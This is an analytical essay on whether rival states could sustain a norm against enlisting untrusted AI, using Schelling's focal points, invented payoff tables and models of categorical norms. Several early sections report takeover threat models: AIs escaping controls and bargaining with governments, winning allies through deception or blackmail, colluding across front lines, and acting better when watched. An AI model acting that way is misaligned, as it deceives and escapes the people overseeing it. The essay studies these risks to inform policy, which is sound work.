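# Could "no help from untrusted AI" be a clear line between rivals?

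## What would a norm against enlisting untrusted AI forbid?

Advanced artificial intelligence can give rivals in war, business and politics a large advantage, but an AI system may be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people who run it. A state or a company could then have to choose between losing to a rival and relying on a system that might work against it. One possible safeguard is a norm, shared by all sides, that no faction enlists an untrusted AI. A faction is any party to a rivalry, such as a state, a company, an army or a political group. An AI is untrusted if its users lack good grounds to believe that it will not work against them. Enlisting it means knowingly relying on its work to gain on a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how adversaries come to respect limits that neither can impose on the other, and his work supplies most of the tools for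 judging whether such a norm could hold. The main doubt is that help from AI can come in small, hidden steps with no obvious place to stop.

### Two rivals, each with an AI it suspects

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute control of a strait. Each runs a powerful AI in its own data centres. Either AI could find holes in the other side's networks, plan a military campaign and design better drones. This help would be enough to settle the dispute if the other side didn't use its own AI. Engineers in both states have noticed that their AI behaves better when it has reason to think someone is watching. They suspect that it has its own aims, but they can't prove this.

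Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values victory at 5, the present stalemate at 3, defeat at 1, and an AI overpowering both governments at 0. Each enlisted AI has a 20% chance of overpowering both governments, independently of the other. If both governments enlist AIs and neither AI takes over, the two AIs cancel out and the stalemate continues. A government that enlists an AI alone can then expect 0.8 × 5 = 4, and its rival 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If both enlist AIs, the chance that neither AI takes over is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so each government can expect 0.64 × 3, or about 1.9.

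| | B refrains | B enlists its AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 3, B 3 (AI takeover 0%) | A 0.8, B 4 (AI takeover 20%) |
| **A enlists its AI** | A 4, B 0.8 (AI takeover 20%) | A 1.9, B 1.9 (AI takeover 36%) |

A gets more by enlisting whether B refrains (4 instead of 3) or enlists (1.9 instead of 0.8). B reasons the same way, so both enlist and get 1.9 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When both enlist, the chance that an AI wins also rises from zero to more than a third. Both governments brought their AIs into the war effort and gave them the access they would need, so no AI had to defeat a government that was guarding against it.

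This result depends heavily on the 20% risk. If the risk rises above 40% and the other numbers stay the same, enlisting alone is worth less than the stalemate. Neither government then wants to go first, though each would still follow the other. Above about 67%, neither would enlist even in reply. Between those two thresholds, the governments are in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a stag hunt to model limits on war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*: mutual restraint gives each side 0.4, mutual total war gives each 0.1, and restraint is the best move for a side that expects restraint. In a stag hunt, a shared expectation of restraint can be enough to sustain it. At a 20% risk it is not enough, and someone has to impose a penalty on lone enlistment that exceeds the one point it gains.

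A government that puts the risk at zero has no use for the norm. By its own estimate, it still gets 3 if both sides enlist untrusted AI, and it gets 5 if it enlists alone. Such governments and companies may be common. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because many of the competitors do not want to slow down and some do not believe in the risks. The case of A and B describes only rivals who both see the danger, and a norm has to start with them.

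### Would AIs seek human allies, and find them?

An AI could also approach a government first. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 conversation with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman imagined AIs that escape their controls and contact a government that lags behind the leaders, such as North Korea's, or China's or Russia's if the United States is ahead. The AIs offer it the technology to catch up in exchange for workers, and for robots or server farms under the AIs' own control. The government could not be sure that the AIs would keep their word, but it could check some of the benefits immediately. If it refused, another government might accept.

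Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he granted that an AI might pose as a human group, such as a crime syndicate looking for servers. Shulman answered that the AIs would have good arguments, superhuman skill at making them, and perhaps the means to threaten leaders one by one. He also cited the small bands of Spanish conquistadors who brought down the Aztec empire because groups with grievances against it joined them. Locals made up most of the invading force, and the Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which allied itself with one Indian kingdom against another until it controlled the subcontinent. The analogy illustrates well how division among locals helps an outsider, but it is weaker as a forecast because a modern government would know how those earlier alliances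 ended.

Karnofsky similarly suggests, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs could win human allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the arrangement hard for the authorities to detect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which a misaligned system persuades people to leave it plugged in, or hacks critical systems to gain bargaining power. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) built a game-theoretic model to help explain why people who share a threat do better to unite against it, and why the threat gains by dividing them.

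Close races add to the pressure. Shulman told Patel that a country one or two years ahead can put off building dangerous robot armies, but one whose rivals are close behind may feel unable to wait. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading American company has two competitors only a month behind it, and their systems include a misaligned model.

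Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that A's AI and B's AI would not hold each other in check. Two AIs with different goals could both do better by siding with each other and dividing the gains than by serving their users, and each might work out, without communicating, that the other had reached the same conclusion. Cold Takes makes a similar point about hopes for a balance of power: if AIs are willing to coordinate across human front lines, what matters is the strength of all AIs against all humans. This would make the 36% in the table too low, but if B enlisted its AI, A would still do better to enlist its own unless the chance of a joint takeover exceeded about 73%.

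There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Shulman thought that AIs under supervision would find a conspiracy "astonishingly difficult", because they must keep producing work that looks good to the humans checking it. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five for the world as a whole, not for each AI that someone enlists. A bargain might also stop short of takeover. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers cases in which humans share power with misaligned systems without losing it entirely. But it adds that systems with long-term goals that had gained power once against their makers' wishes would probably have reason to seek more, so a government that enlisted such a system for one campaign could not count on the arrangement ending with the campaign.

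All of these writers attribute the problem to the AI's divergent aims. Some people in online debates about AI risk blame failed institutions instead. They argue that humans also have conflicting aims but mostly live in peace because laws and bargains make fighting a poor choice, and that wars begin when those arrangements break down. In their view, if a future war sets some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs, "misaligned" would mean little more than "on the other side". For example, an AI that served North Korea faithfully would be misaligned only with North Korea's enemies.

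Goldstein holds part of this view. War destroys resources, so two sides with opposed goals can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. They fail to reach it when they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep their word. But he expects both problems to be especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because the habits and institutions that limit human conflicts may not carry over to conflicts with AIs.

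The institutional reply is right that neither A nor B would be tempted without the dispute over the strait, but this offers them little help. Settling every human quarrel is probably harder than building safer AI, and each government faces a danger from its own system whatever the other does. A norm against enlisting untrusted AI would itself be a small institution, and A and B could try to build it before they have settled the quarrel or fixed their AI systems.

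### Norms, bright lines and focal points

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that lasts because others disapprove of or punish breaches. It needs no written text or court, as with queuing for a bus. For A and B, the norm would have to fill the gap left by the table, by making either side lose more than it gains if it enlists untrusted AI when the other does not.

A bright line is a rule whose breach people can recognise without weighing the circumstances, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour". "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and applying it requires judging the speed, the traffic and the weather together. A standard usually fits the individual case better, but a bright line leaves less to argue about, which matters a good deal when the parties are enemies with no judge in common.

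A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Goldstein gives the example of a game in which players who cannot talk each name a number above zero and win a prize if they match. They tend to pick 1. In tacit bargaining, adversaries similarly reach a mutual limit through their conduct and expectations, with little or no communication. For example, A might keep its AI out of its naval headquarters, let B find out, and wait to see whether B does the same.

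Goldstein worries that humans and AIs at war would lack focal points, since AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing ours. A norm against enlisting untrusted AI avoids this problem because it would hold between A and B, two human governments with plenty in common, and would not require any restraint from the AIs.

### Accepting, help, untrusted

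"No faction accepts help from an untrusted AI" sounds plain enough, but three of its words are uncertain.

Accepting could mean asking for the AI's work, using it, or only benefiting from it. Suppose A's AI shuts down B's power grid without orders, and A's navy sails the next morning. Or suppose an ally gives A a battle plan without saying that an AI wrote it. The definition of enlisting above requires knowledge, so it excuses a government tricked by a disguised AI, as in Patel's example of the crime syndicate, but it also lets any government claim that it didn't know.

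Help can range from proofreading an order to commanding a fleet, and its purpose also complicates where to draw the line. Shulman told Patel that part of his hope for a good outcome is that people might extract useful safety research from AIs they cannot fully trust, while they still control the hardware. A norm against all help would forbid this research, while a norm against enlisting would allow it because the work does not aim at gaining on a rival. But a state that learns to control its AI sooner can also use it sooner, and B may not see the difference between such research and an attempt to gain on it.

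Whether an AI counts as untrusted depends on what its users have reason to believe about it, as well as on the AI itself. The norm is not a general ban on military AI, because it would allow A to use an AI that is in fact loyal to A, even though that AI threatens B. It would forbid using an openly hostile AI, but few people may be tempted to use one anyway. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that plotters are less likely to use an obviously misaligned system, whereas a deceptive one might help their coup succeed and then take power itself. The norm therefore matters most for systems that seem trustworthy to some of the people deciding whether to use them. One contributor to the online discussion *Why do they collude with each other* points out that, beyond some level of capability, humans would probably be unable to settle arguments about which factions are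 misaligned.

### Four tests for a line

Any wording of the norm, broad or narrow, has to answer four questions.

1. Is the line distinct in kind? It should separate one sort of act from another. A cap of 100 requests a day to the AI does not, because the 101st request is the same sort of act as the 100th.
2. Does it stand out as the only obvious choice? "No AI in war", "no AI in command of weapons" and "no AI that has failed a safety test" may each be distinct in kind. If A has one of them in mind and B another, each will think that it is keeping the bargain and that the other is cheating.
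3. Can others see a breach? B can count A's ships from a satellite. It cannot see from there who, or what, drew up their orders.
4. Does it track the danger? A ban on humanoid robots at military parades would be easy to state and easy to check, and it would prevent nothing.

The tests can conflict. A rule against enlisting any AI with more than a 20% chance of turning on its users would track the danger closely. But 20% is no easier to justify than 15% or 25%, and neither A nor B can measure that chance for its own AI, let alone for the other's.

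## How do rivals settle on a limit without negotiating it?

A and B may refuse to discuss limits on AI, because the side that raises the subject can seem eager for a deal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that rivals can often reach a limit without discussing it, and he tried to work out which limits they can reach. He started with easier problems, in which people want the same thing but cannot talk to each other.

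### Meeting without talking

A man loses his wife in a department store, and they haven't agreed on a place to meet. Guessing where she would normally go doesn't help him, because she is trying to predict him too. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other also finds it obvious. Schelling gave puzzles like this to an informal sample of people, who couldn't communicate and succeeded only if their answers matched.

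| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads (36 people, against 6 for tails) |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | Upper left corner (24 of 41) |
| Write any positive number | 1 (two-fifths of respondents) |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 (12 of 41) |
| Meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged | Grand Central Station (more than half) |
| Choose the minute of that meeting | Noon (almost everyone) |
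| Find a fellow parachutist, using a map | The bridge (7 of 8) |

None of these answers is right in itself. Noon works only because other people choose it too. Grand Central Station may have been a common choice because Schelling surveyed people in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. A focal point therefore depends on who the parties are and what they know about each other.

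It also depends on having no similar alternatives. One of Schelling's maps showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven people went to the house and met there, while four others each picked a different crossroads and met nobody. When Schelling drew many houses and one crossroads, people tended to go to the crossroads. Someone who goes to one of three similar houses has only a one-in-three chance of finding their partner there, even though a house may be more noticeable than a crossroads.

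### When the two sides want different outcomes

Rivals also prefer different outcomes. Schelling illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins by catching Holmes and Holmes wins by escaping, their interests conflict completely and each wants to be unpredictable. If both win by getting off at the same station, they have the department-store problem. Bargaining falls between these cases. Both gain by choosing the same station, but Holmes gains more at one and Moriarty at another. A and B are bargaining in this sense if both prefer a shared limit on AI to none, but each would like a limit that burdens the other more.

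Schelling changed the prizes in his puzzles to test the effect of opposed interests. In one version, if both players chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 players it favoured and 15 of the 22 who would have gained more from tails. On these figures, a random pair would match about 58% of the time, compared with about 76% in the version with equal prizes. Schelling stressed that his respondents beat chance, but opposed interests removed most of their advantage over a coin toss.

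People coordinated more often when the cue was stronger. In a game for three, each player had one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Of 40 respondents, 33 wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 who held the letter C. In another puzzle, two commanders each drew a line on a map for their troops to hold. Both wanted as much land as possible, but they would have to fight if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen people on each side drew their line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, so only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them avoided a battle.

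A commander still has good reason to stop at a river that leaves him with the worse land, because he can't expect the enemy to think of any other line. The obvious choice can even be bad for both sides. For example, two parachutists who land close together but far from the only house on the map will both walk to the house, because neither knows the other is near.

The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a simple model to show why the disadvantaged side puts up with such an arrangement. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If everyone expects the first person to claim it, the second does best by deferring and getting nothing, since they would lose 1 by claiming it too.

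Myerson adds that a focal point can only help people choose among outcomes that are already stable, meaning that nobody gains by departing from them alone. People will defect from any other outcome, even if a leader urges them towards it. Mutual restraint between A and B isn't stable at a 20% risk of takeover, so even an obvious line can't keep them to it unless others punish a lone breach.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

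Schelling thought the warring sides in the Second World War had abstained from poison gas largely by tacit agreement. He listed other limits they might have tried: gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, gas only from vehicles or projectiles, or no gas without warning. Some of these might have made sense, and many might have been more even-handed. But a government that silently adopted one of them couldn't expect its enemy to pick the same one, whereas "no gas" left no details to guess. A failed first attempt might also have ruined the chance of any limit.

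He saw the same pattern in the Korean War. The fighting stayed on a peninsula with a river along most of its northern border, and the United States used no atomic weapons. A limit on the size of atomic bombs, or on their targets, would have been much harder to keep stable. In Indochina, the United States gave French forces equipment but sent no people to fight. A country can show that it is staying out of a ground war by sending no ground troops, but once it has sent some, it has no comparable way to show how many more it intends to send.

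"Some AI help" raises the same kind of questions as "some gas": which tasks, how much, at what level of command, and with how many humans checking the work. "No AI help" avoids these questions, which is probably the best argument Schelling's work offers for a total ban. But A and B need a narrower norm that forbids only untrusted AI, and the word "untrusted" brings back the kind of detail that "no gas" left out.

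A and B also start from a different place, because they already run powerful AIs in their data centres. A total ban would require them to give those up, and Schelling's respondents favoured leaving things as they were. In one puzzle, one player got a sheet marked with an X and the other got a blank sheet, and they won only if exactly one X remained at the end. Most players left their sheets alone, although they could also have won if one had erased the X and the other had written one.

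Schelling did not claim to know how likely such limits are. He wrote that the limits on the Korean War and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than all his puzzles. The theory did give a better idea of where to look for the terms of an agreement.

### Why nuclear weapons became a class apart

By 1960, engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use with modest equipment, and some strategists argued that these had become just another kind of artillery. In an appendix to his book, Schelling replied that these strategists were considering the effects of weapons and overlooking how limits arise. The land was much the same a hundred miles to either side of the Soviet–Iranian border, but an army that crossed the border would still have taken a dramatic step. If the Soviet Union had tolerated the crossing, neither side could have named an obvious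 place further in where the advance would stop.

Schelling thought nuclear weapons were different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different". Each side expected the other to treat them as special, and had reason to fear that if this limit broke, the two sides would not find another in time. He thought an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would strengthen this tradition, while using nuclear explosives to move earth on building projects would weaken it. Using the weapons even once in a war would probably destroy it for good.

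Schelling proposed another game to show which limits rivals could share. Each player writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and everyone wins a prize if all the limits match. The limit can refer to the size of the weapons, their targets, who may use them, or anything else. Players can also write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons". Schelling predicted that few or no other players would match anyone who wrote something complicated. This was a thought experiment, so it illustrates his claim but doesn't test it.

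He also argued that more versatile weapons make partial limits harder to find. When weapons come in every size and suit every kind of target, there is no natural break between one use and the next. AI is at least as versatile, since the same system can correct a supply list and plan an invasion. Unlike nuclear weapons, it also has a great many peaceful uses. If everyday reliance on AI has the same effect as Schelling's nuclear earth-moving, it will make a tradition of abstention harder to start.

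### What makes a limit stand out

Five features recur in Schelling's examples.

- Both sides can state the limit simply, without working out details. After long negotiations over what countries should pay into UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, the winning formula was 1% of gross national product.
- It is unique. A river works because the map has only one, while several equally good roads would leave each commander guessing.
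- It marks a difference in kind. Sending any troops at all is a new sort of act, whereas sending a few more is a change of degree.
- It has a precedent. Several Middle Eastern oil agreements quickly settled on a 50–50 split in the years after the Second World War, following one another's pattern.
- It offers a natural stopping place. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can plausibly refuse to go further, but one who retreats to 49% will look ready to keep sliding.

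These features mainly affect whether a line is distinct in kind and whether it is the only obvious choice. They don't ensure that anyone can see a breach, or that the line excludes the dangerous cases. "No AI help" is simple and distinct in kind. It has no precedent of its own, although A and B could appeal to the older limits on gas and nuclear weapons.

### What a difference of one dollar does

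Later experimenters confirmed that people coordinate well when their interests agree. In 1994, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked one group of people to answer questions such as "name a flower" however they liked, and a second group to try to match an unseen partner's answers. People in the second group gave the same answers as each other much more often. This suggests, as Schelling had supposed, that people trying to coordinate do more than report their own favourites.

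Focal points work less well when players' interests differ. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of players to choose the same Chicago skyscraper without communicating, either the famous Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. When matching on either building would pay both players $100, 90% of 60 respondents chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair could expect to match 82% of the time. When one player would get $101 and the other $100, and the building determined who got the extra dollar, only 60% of 99 respondents chose the Sears Tower. If people in both roles chose it equally often, a random pair would match about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

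Schelling expected a focal point to survive when each side's own interest matters less than the need to coordinate, a conjecture restated in *Focal Points and Payoff Information*. A $1 conflict with $100 at stake seems to meet that condition easily. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests "level-k" thinking as an explanation for why coordination can still fail. In this account, people start from an instinctive choice and reason only a step or two ahead about what the other will do. The instinctive choice is the famous building when the prizes are equal, but it may be the building that pays more when they are unequal. Players who then reason different numbers of steps can easily choose different buildings.

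Governments facing war might try harder to coordinate than students competing for $100. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* tested a small-scale version of this idea by varying the prizes. Larger prizes improved coordination on the obvious choice when both players received the same amount, but made no difference when they received different amounts.

The skyscraper experiment is limited as evidence about real rivals. Crawford and colleagues asked people to imagine playing against a University of Chicago student, and each person chose only once, whereas governments can watch each other for months and adjust. The experiment also offered just two options, each of which paid a different player more, so a player who disliked the Sears Tower had a clear alternative. Schelling's commanders were competing for land but had no clear alternative to the river, and more than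 half chose it. This contrast may explain much of the difference in results, though Schelling's sample was small and informal. If so, a conflict of interest does the most damage to coordination when each side has its own line to hold out for.

### Does talking solve the problem?

Even if A and B did negotiate, Schelling thought that focal points would still influence the result, and he gave a formal reason in another appendix. Suppose two people must agree how to divide some money before midnight, and both have the same opportunities to make and change offers. There must be some last moment at which either can change an offer. Each makes that final offer without knowing the other's, so the negotiation ends in a game without communication. As *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains, if both know which division would stand out in that last game, they can expect it to stand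 out during the talks as well. Neither then has a reason to accept less earlier.

An experiment by Isoni and colleagues (2014), described in an American Economic Association research summary, supports this. Two players bargained through computers over valuable disks on a board. If both claimed the same disk and neither withdrew before the end, both got nothing. A disk's position didn't affect its value or who could claim it. The layout still seemed to influence who got what, as if players had thought "you take the disks on your side and I take the ones on mine".

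Talking can also bring competing ideas of fairness into view. Crawford (2009), in *First-Year M. Phil Experimental Economics Lectures, Hilary Term 2010*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two people had 10 or 12 minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing. The players could split the tickets equally, with 50 each, or equalize their expected winnings at $4 each by giving 80 tickets to the $5 player and 20 to the $20 player.

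Almost all players agreed on 50–50 when they knew only their own prizes. When both players knew both prizes, the average agreement fell about halfway between the two rules, and the results varied much more. Across the experiments, 8% to 33% of pairs reached no agreement. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one rule, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

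### Rivals who would lose unequally

Two rivals will rarely lose the same amount by giving up AI. Suppose that A has the better AI and B the better navy. B would then prefer a total ban, while A would prefer to ban only AI that commands weapons, so that it could still use AI for planning. Suppose also that others would punish any breach of a shared line severely enough to deter it. If the two governments follow different lines, each thinks the other is cheating, so both enlist their AIs and get 1.9 each, as before. The remaining numbers are also invented.

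| | B follows "no AI at all" | B follows "no AI in command of weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows "no AI at all"** | A 2.5, B 3.5 | A 1.9, B 1.9 |
| **A follows "no AI in command of weapons"** | A 1.9, B 1.9 | A 3.5, B 2.5 |

Each government would rather accept the other's line, with a payoff of 2.5, than have no limit. But if neither line is more obvious than the other, both may hold out. The standard prediction in game theory is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Compared with having no limit, a government gains 1.6 from sharing its favourite line and 0.6 from sharing the other. If p is the chance that A holds out for its favourite, B is indifferent when 0.6 × p = 1.6 × (1 − p), which makes p about 73%. The same holds for B. They then match only about 40% of the time, and each can expect about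 2.3, which is less than the 2.5 from accepting the other's line. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that players with unequal prizes coordinated at close to the rate that a mixed equilibrium predicts.

A and B could also argue about fairness, as the lottery players did. B can say that a fair norm applies the same rule to both, while A can say that it requires equal sacrifice and demand that B keep some of its ships in port in return. Comparing everything each side would give up might therefore make agreement harder. In one version of Roth's experiment, only the $20 player knew both prizes and usually kept them secret. Many of the $5 players suspected something was unfair, but most still settled for 50–50, the only rule both sides had the information to apply. Similarly, if B doesn't know how good A's AI is, the two may find it easier to agree on a plain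 ban.

An unequal loss does not by itself rule out a shared line. In the table, A gets less than B from a total ban, but still 0.6 more than it would get with no limit. If "no AI at all" were the only line either government could expect the other to think of, A would have good reason to accept it. The second line makes agreement harder because A can hold out for it. Even without a second line, A would reject a total ban, however clearly it stood out, if its navy were so weak that the ban left it with only 1.5, because it would be better off with no limit.

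## Why is a line across a continuous scale hard to enforce together?

Even if A and B both recognise a line, somebody has to punish a breach by one of them. If A enlists its AI, B could reply by enlisting its own, but that brings both AIs into the war, which the two governments wanted to avoid. Suppose two neutral states, C and D, trade with A and could impose sanctions on it. If only one of them acts, A can buy from the other, and the sanctions mainly hurt the state that imposed them. C and D are witnesses, meaning each observes a possible breach and must decide whether to join in punishing it.

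*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) models witnesses in this position. It compares threshold norms, which apply when a continuous quantity passes a set level ("do not kill more than 1% of your civilians"), with categorical norms, which apply to a kind of act ("do not use chemical weapons"). It concludes that witnesses who cannot share what they know can enforce a categorical norm together, but not a threshold norm.

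### How sure must a witness be?

In the model, each witness either punishes or holds back, and its payoff depends on what the other witness does. The table shows C's payoffs, using the numbers from the draft. D's payoffs are symmetric.

| | D punishes | D holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **C punishes** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **C holds back** | c = 2 | d = 4 |

C does best by matching D, because a is greater than c and d is greater than b. (Hoffman and colleagues swap the meanings of b and c in their text, but their payoff table and worked example use the meanings given here.) The amount of AI that A used is not in the table, so it matters to C only as a clue to what D will do.

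Let x be the probability, in C's view, that D will punish. C can then expect ax + b(1 − x) from punishing and cx + d(1 − x) from holding back. Punishing is better when (a − c)x is greater than (d − b)(1 − x), which means that x must be greater than

p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

This p is the required confidence, the minimum probability a witness must assign to the other punishing before it is better off punishing too. It rises with d − b, the loss from punishing when D doesn't, and falls with a − c, the loss from staying out when D punishes. With the numbers in the table, p is 4/6, or about 0.67.

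### How a threshold comes apart

Suppose the norm lets A use up to 1,000 hours of AI planning work a week. C and D each privately estimate A's use. Each estimate can be off by up to 100 hours in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. Before estimating, neither state had reason to think one level of use more likely than another. They intend to punish A whenever their estimates exceed 1,000 hours.

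1. C's estimate comes out at almost exactly 1,000 hours. D's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so C thinks D is 50% likely to punish. C can expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 from punishing and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 from holding back, so it holds back.
2. C also holds back at 1,010 or 1,020 hours. It becomes two-thirds sure that D's estimate exceeds 1,000 only when its own reaches about 1,037.
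3. D works this out and also waits for an estimate of 1,037. C must now be two-thirds sure that D's estimate exceeds 1,037, so it waits for about 1,073.
4. Each further round of this reasoning adds about 37 hours. After ten rounds the threshold has reached 1,367, and no higher level is any more stable than the first.

The 37-hour step comes from a formula that Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues derived in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the paper. If estimates can be off by up to 100 hours, a witness whose estimate is k hours over the threshold should assign a probability of 1 − (200 − k)²/80,000 to the other witness's estimate being over it too. This probability is two-thirds when k is about 37.

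If p is below 0.5, the threshold falls instead of rising. At p = 0.33, C would want to punish at 963 hours, then at 927, and eventually no matter what A did, so A would have no reason to hold back. The threshold is stable only if p is exactly 0.5, which would be a coincidence.

C and D don't have to reason this through themselves. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread and a few players tried random thresholds. In the basic model, everyone ended up either always punishing or never punishing. They report similar results for larger groups of witnesses and for sanctions that vary in size.

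C and D also can't make the threshold enforceable by agreeing to treat each estimate as just "over" or "under", because C would still know that its estimate was 1,005 and that D could easily have got 995.

### Why a yes-or-no breach is different

Now suppose the norm forbids any AI help, and C and D each have a test that gives only a positive or a negative result, as when inspectors look for traces of a chemical weapon. Hoffman and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a breach is 20% and each test is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be breaches.

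C's test is positive in 190 of the 200 breaches and, by mistake, in 40 of the other 800 cases. D's test is also positive in about 182 of those 230 cases, or 79%. That is more than the required 67%, so C punishes. When C's test is negative, D's is positive only about 6% of the time, so C holds back. Neither result leaves C close to changing its decision, so the slide never starts.

Yoeli and colleagues give the exact range of p for which such a norm can hold. Putting different numbers into their formula shows how quickly errors narrow that range.

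| Chance of a breach | Error rate of each test | Norm can hold if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.06 and 0.79 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.24 and 0.50 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 and 0.50 |

With p at 0.67, C and D can enforce the norm only if their tests are wrong no more than about 9% of the time, so they can at 5% but not at 20%. In the last row, where breaches are rare, half of all positive results are false alarms, so C can't count on D having got a positive result too. A norm that almost everyone keeps may therefore need better tests than one that states break often. The model also assumes that tests miss breaches no more often than they raise false alarms, which is probably too optimistic because AI help is easy to hide.

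Even with good tests, C and D might never punish anyone, because if each expects the other to hold back, holding back is also stable. A clear category makes joint punishment possible, but C and D still need a reason to expect it of each other, such as a precedent or a focal point.

### "Any AI help" and "more than modest AI help"

A ban on "more than modest AI help" is a threshold norm that doesn't specify a number. C has to estimate how much help A's AI gave and guess what D means by "modest". Suppose C learns that A used its AI to write supply schedules and run one battle simulation. C might think this is too much, but it can't be sure D will agree, so it waits for a worse case. D waits for the same reason, and A learns that it can use this much help without being punished.

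"Any AI help" works better if C and D get yes-or-no evidence, such as a leaked log showing that the AI worked in A's headquarters. If they judge from the electricity that A's data centres use, they have only an estimate of how many hours the AI helped, and "any" just means a threshold at zero hours. If the estimate can be wrong by 100 hours and C's comes out at 20, C can't tell whether the AI helped at all or whether D's estimate is above zero.

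A broad category also forbids harmless acts. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a categorical norm is less efficient than a well-placed threshold. They cite the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that chemical weapons would be more effective or humane than conventional ones. Similarly, a total ban on AI help would require C and D to punish A for letting an AI correct a supply list. If A and B both already use AI for such chores, C and D would have to sanction both or give up the ban.

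Narrowing the ban to untrusted AI avoids this, but trust is a matter of degree. If C thinks A's case for trusting its AI was slightly too weak, it can't be confident that D agrees. C and D would again have to rely on a threshold, this time on a scale of trustworthiness.

### When thresholds survive

Many thresholds do work, including speed limits and pollution limits. Yoeli and colleagues give a general condition that helps explain when a threshold can last among witnesses with private readings. As a witness's reading crosses the line, the probability that witness assigns to the other punishing must rise from below p to above it. In the example of 1,000 hours, that probability is about 0.5 on both sides of the line, so it never crosses the required 0.67 there.

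Shared measurement removes the problem because each witness knows what the other has seen. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a norm that Harvard students wear flip-flops only when a large public thermometer shows at least 95 degrees. They also suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. If C and D could both read a meter on A's data centres, and each knew that the other could, a limit of 1,000 hours would be no harder to enforce than a total ban. The meter could be somewhat inaccurate, as long as both saw the same figure. A and B would first have to accept the meter, and some institution would have to run it.

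A single enforcer can act without guessing what anyone else will do. The United States Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company whose pollution exceeds a numerical limit, whether or not other agencies join in. Likewise, if C made most of the advanced chips that A needed, it could cut off supplies once A's use of AI passed any level C chose. A state acting for its own sake doesn't have to guess either. C can refuse to share military secrets with A once it thinks A relies too heavily on AI, and whether that is wise doesn't depend on D's opinion.

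Several enforcers can get the same result by committing themselves in advance. Hoffman's (2018) seminar abstract, *A Model of Categorical Norms, Plausible Deniability and other Quirky Features*, contrasted punishment that one governing body can commit to with punishment that needs coordination, such as public protests and multilateral sanctions. C and D could sign a treaty under which sanctions start automatically at 1,000 hours. But the treaty would have to leave them no discretion, because a government with an estimate of 1,005 would otherwise be tempted to round it down.

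Thresholds can also survive when the scale has only a few levels. With ten possible levels and readings that can be one level too high or too low, Hoffman and colleagues find that a threshold can hold if p is between 0.33 and 0.67. With 20 levels and errors of up to two levels, the range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.60. (Yoeli and colleagues state a formula that would make these ranges twice as wide, but the probabilities in their own proof support the narrower ones.)

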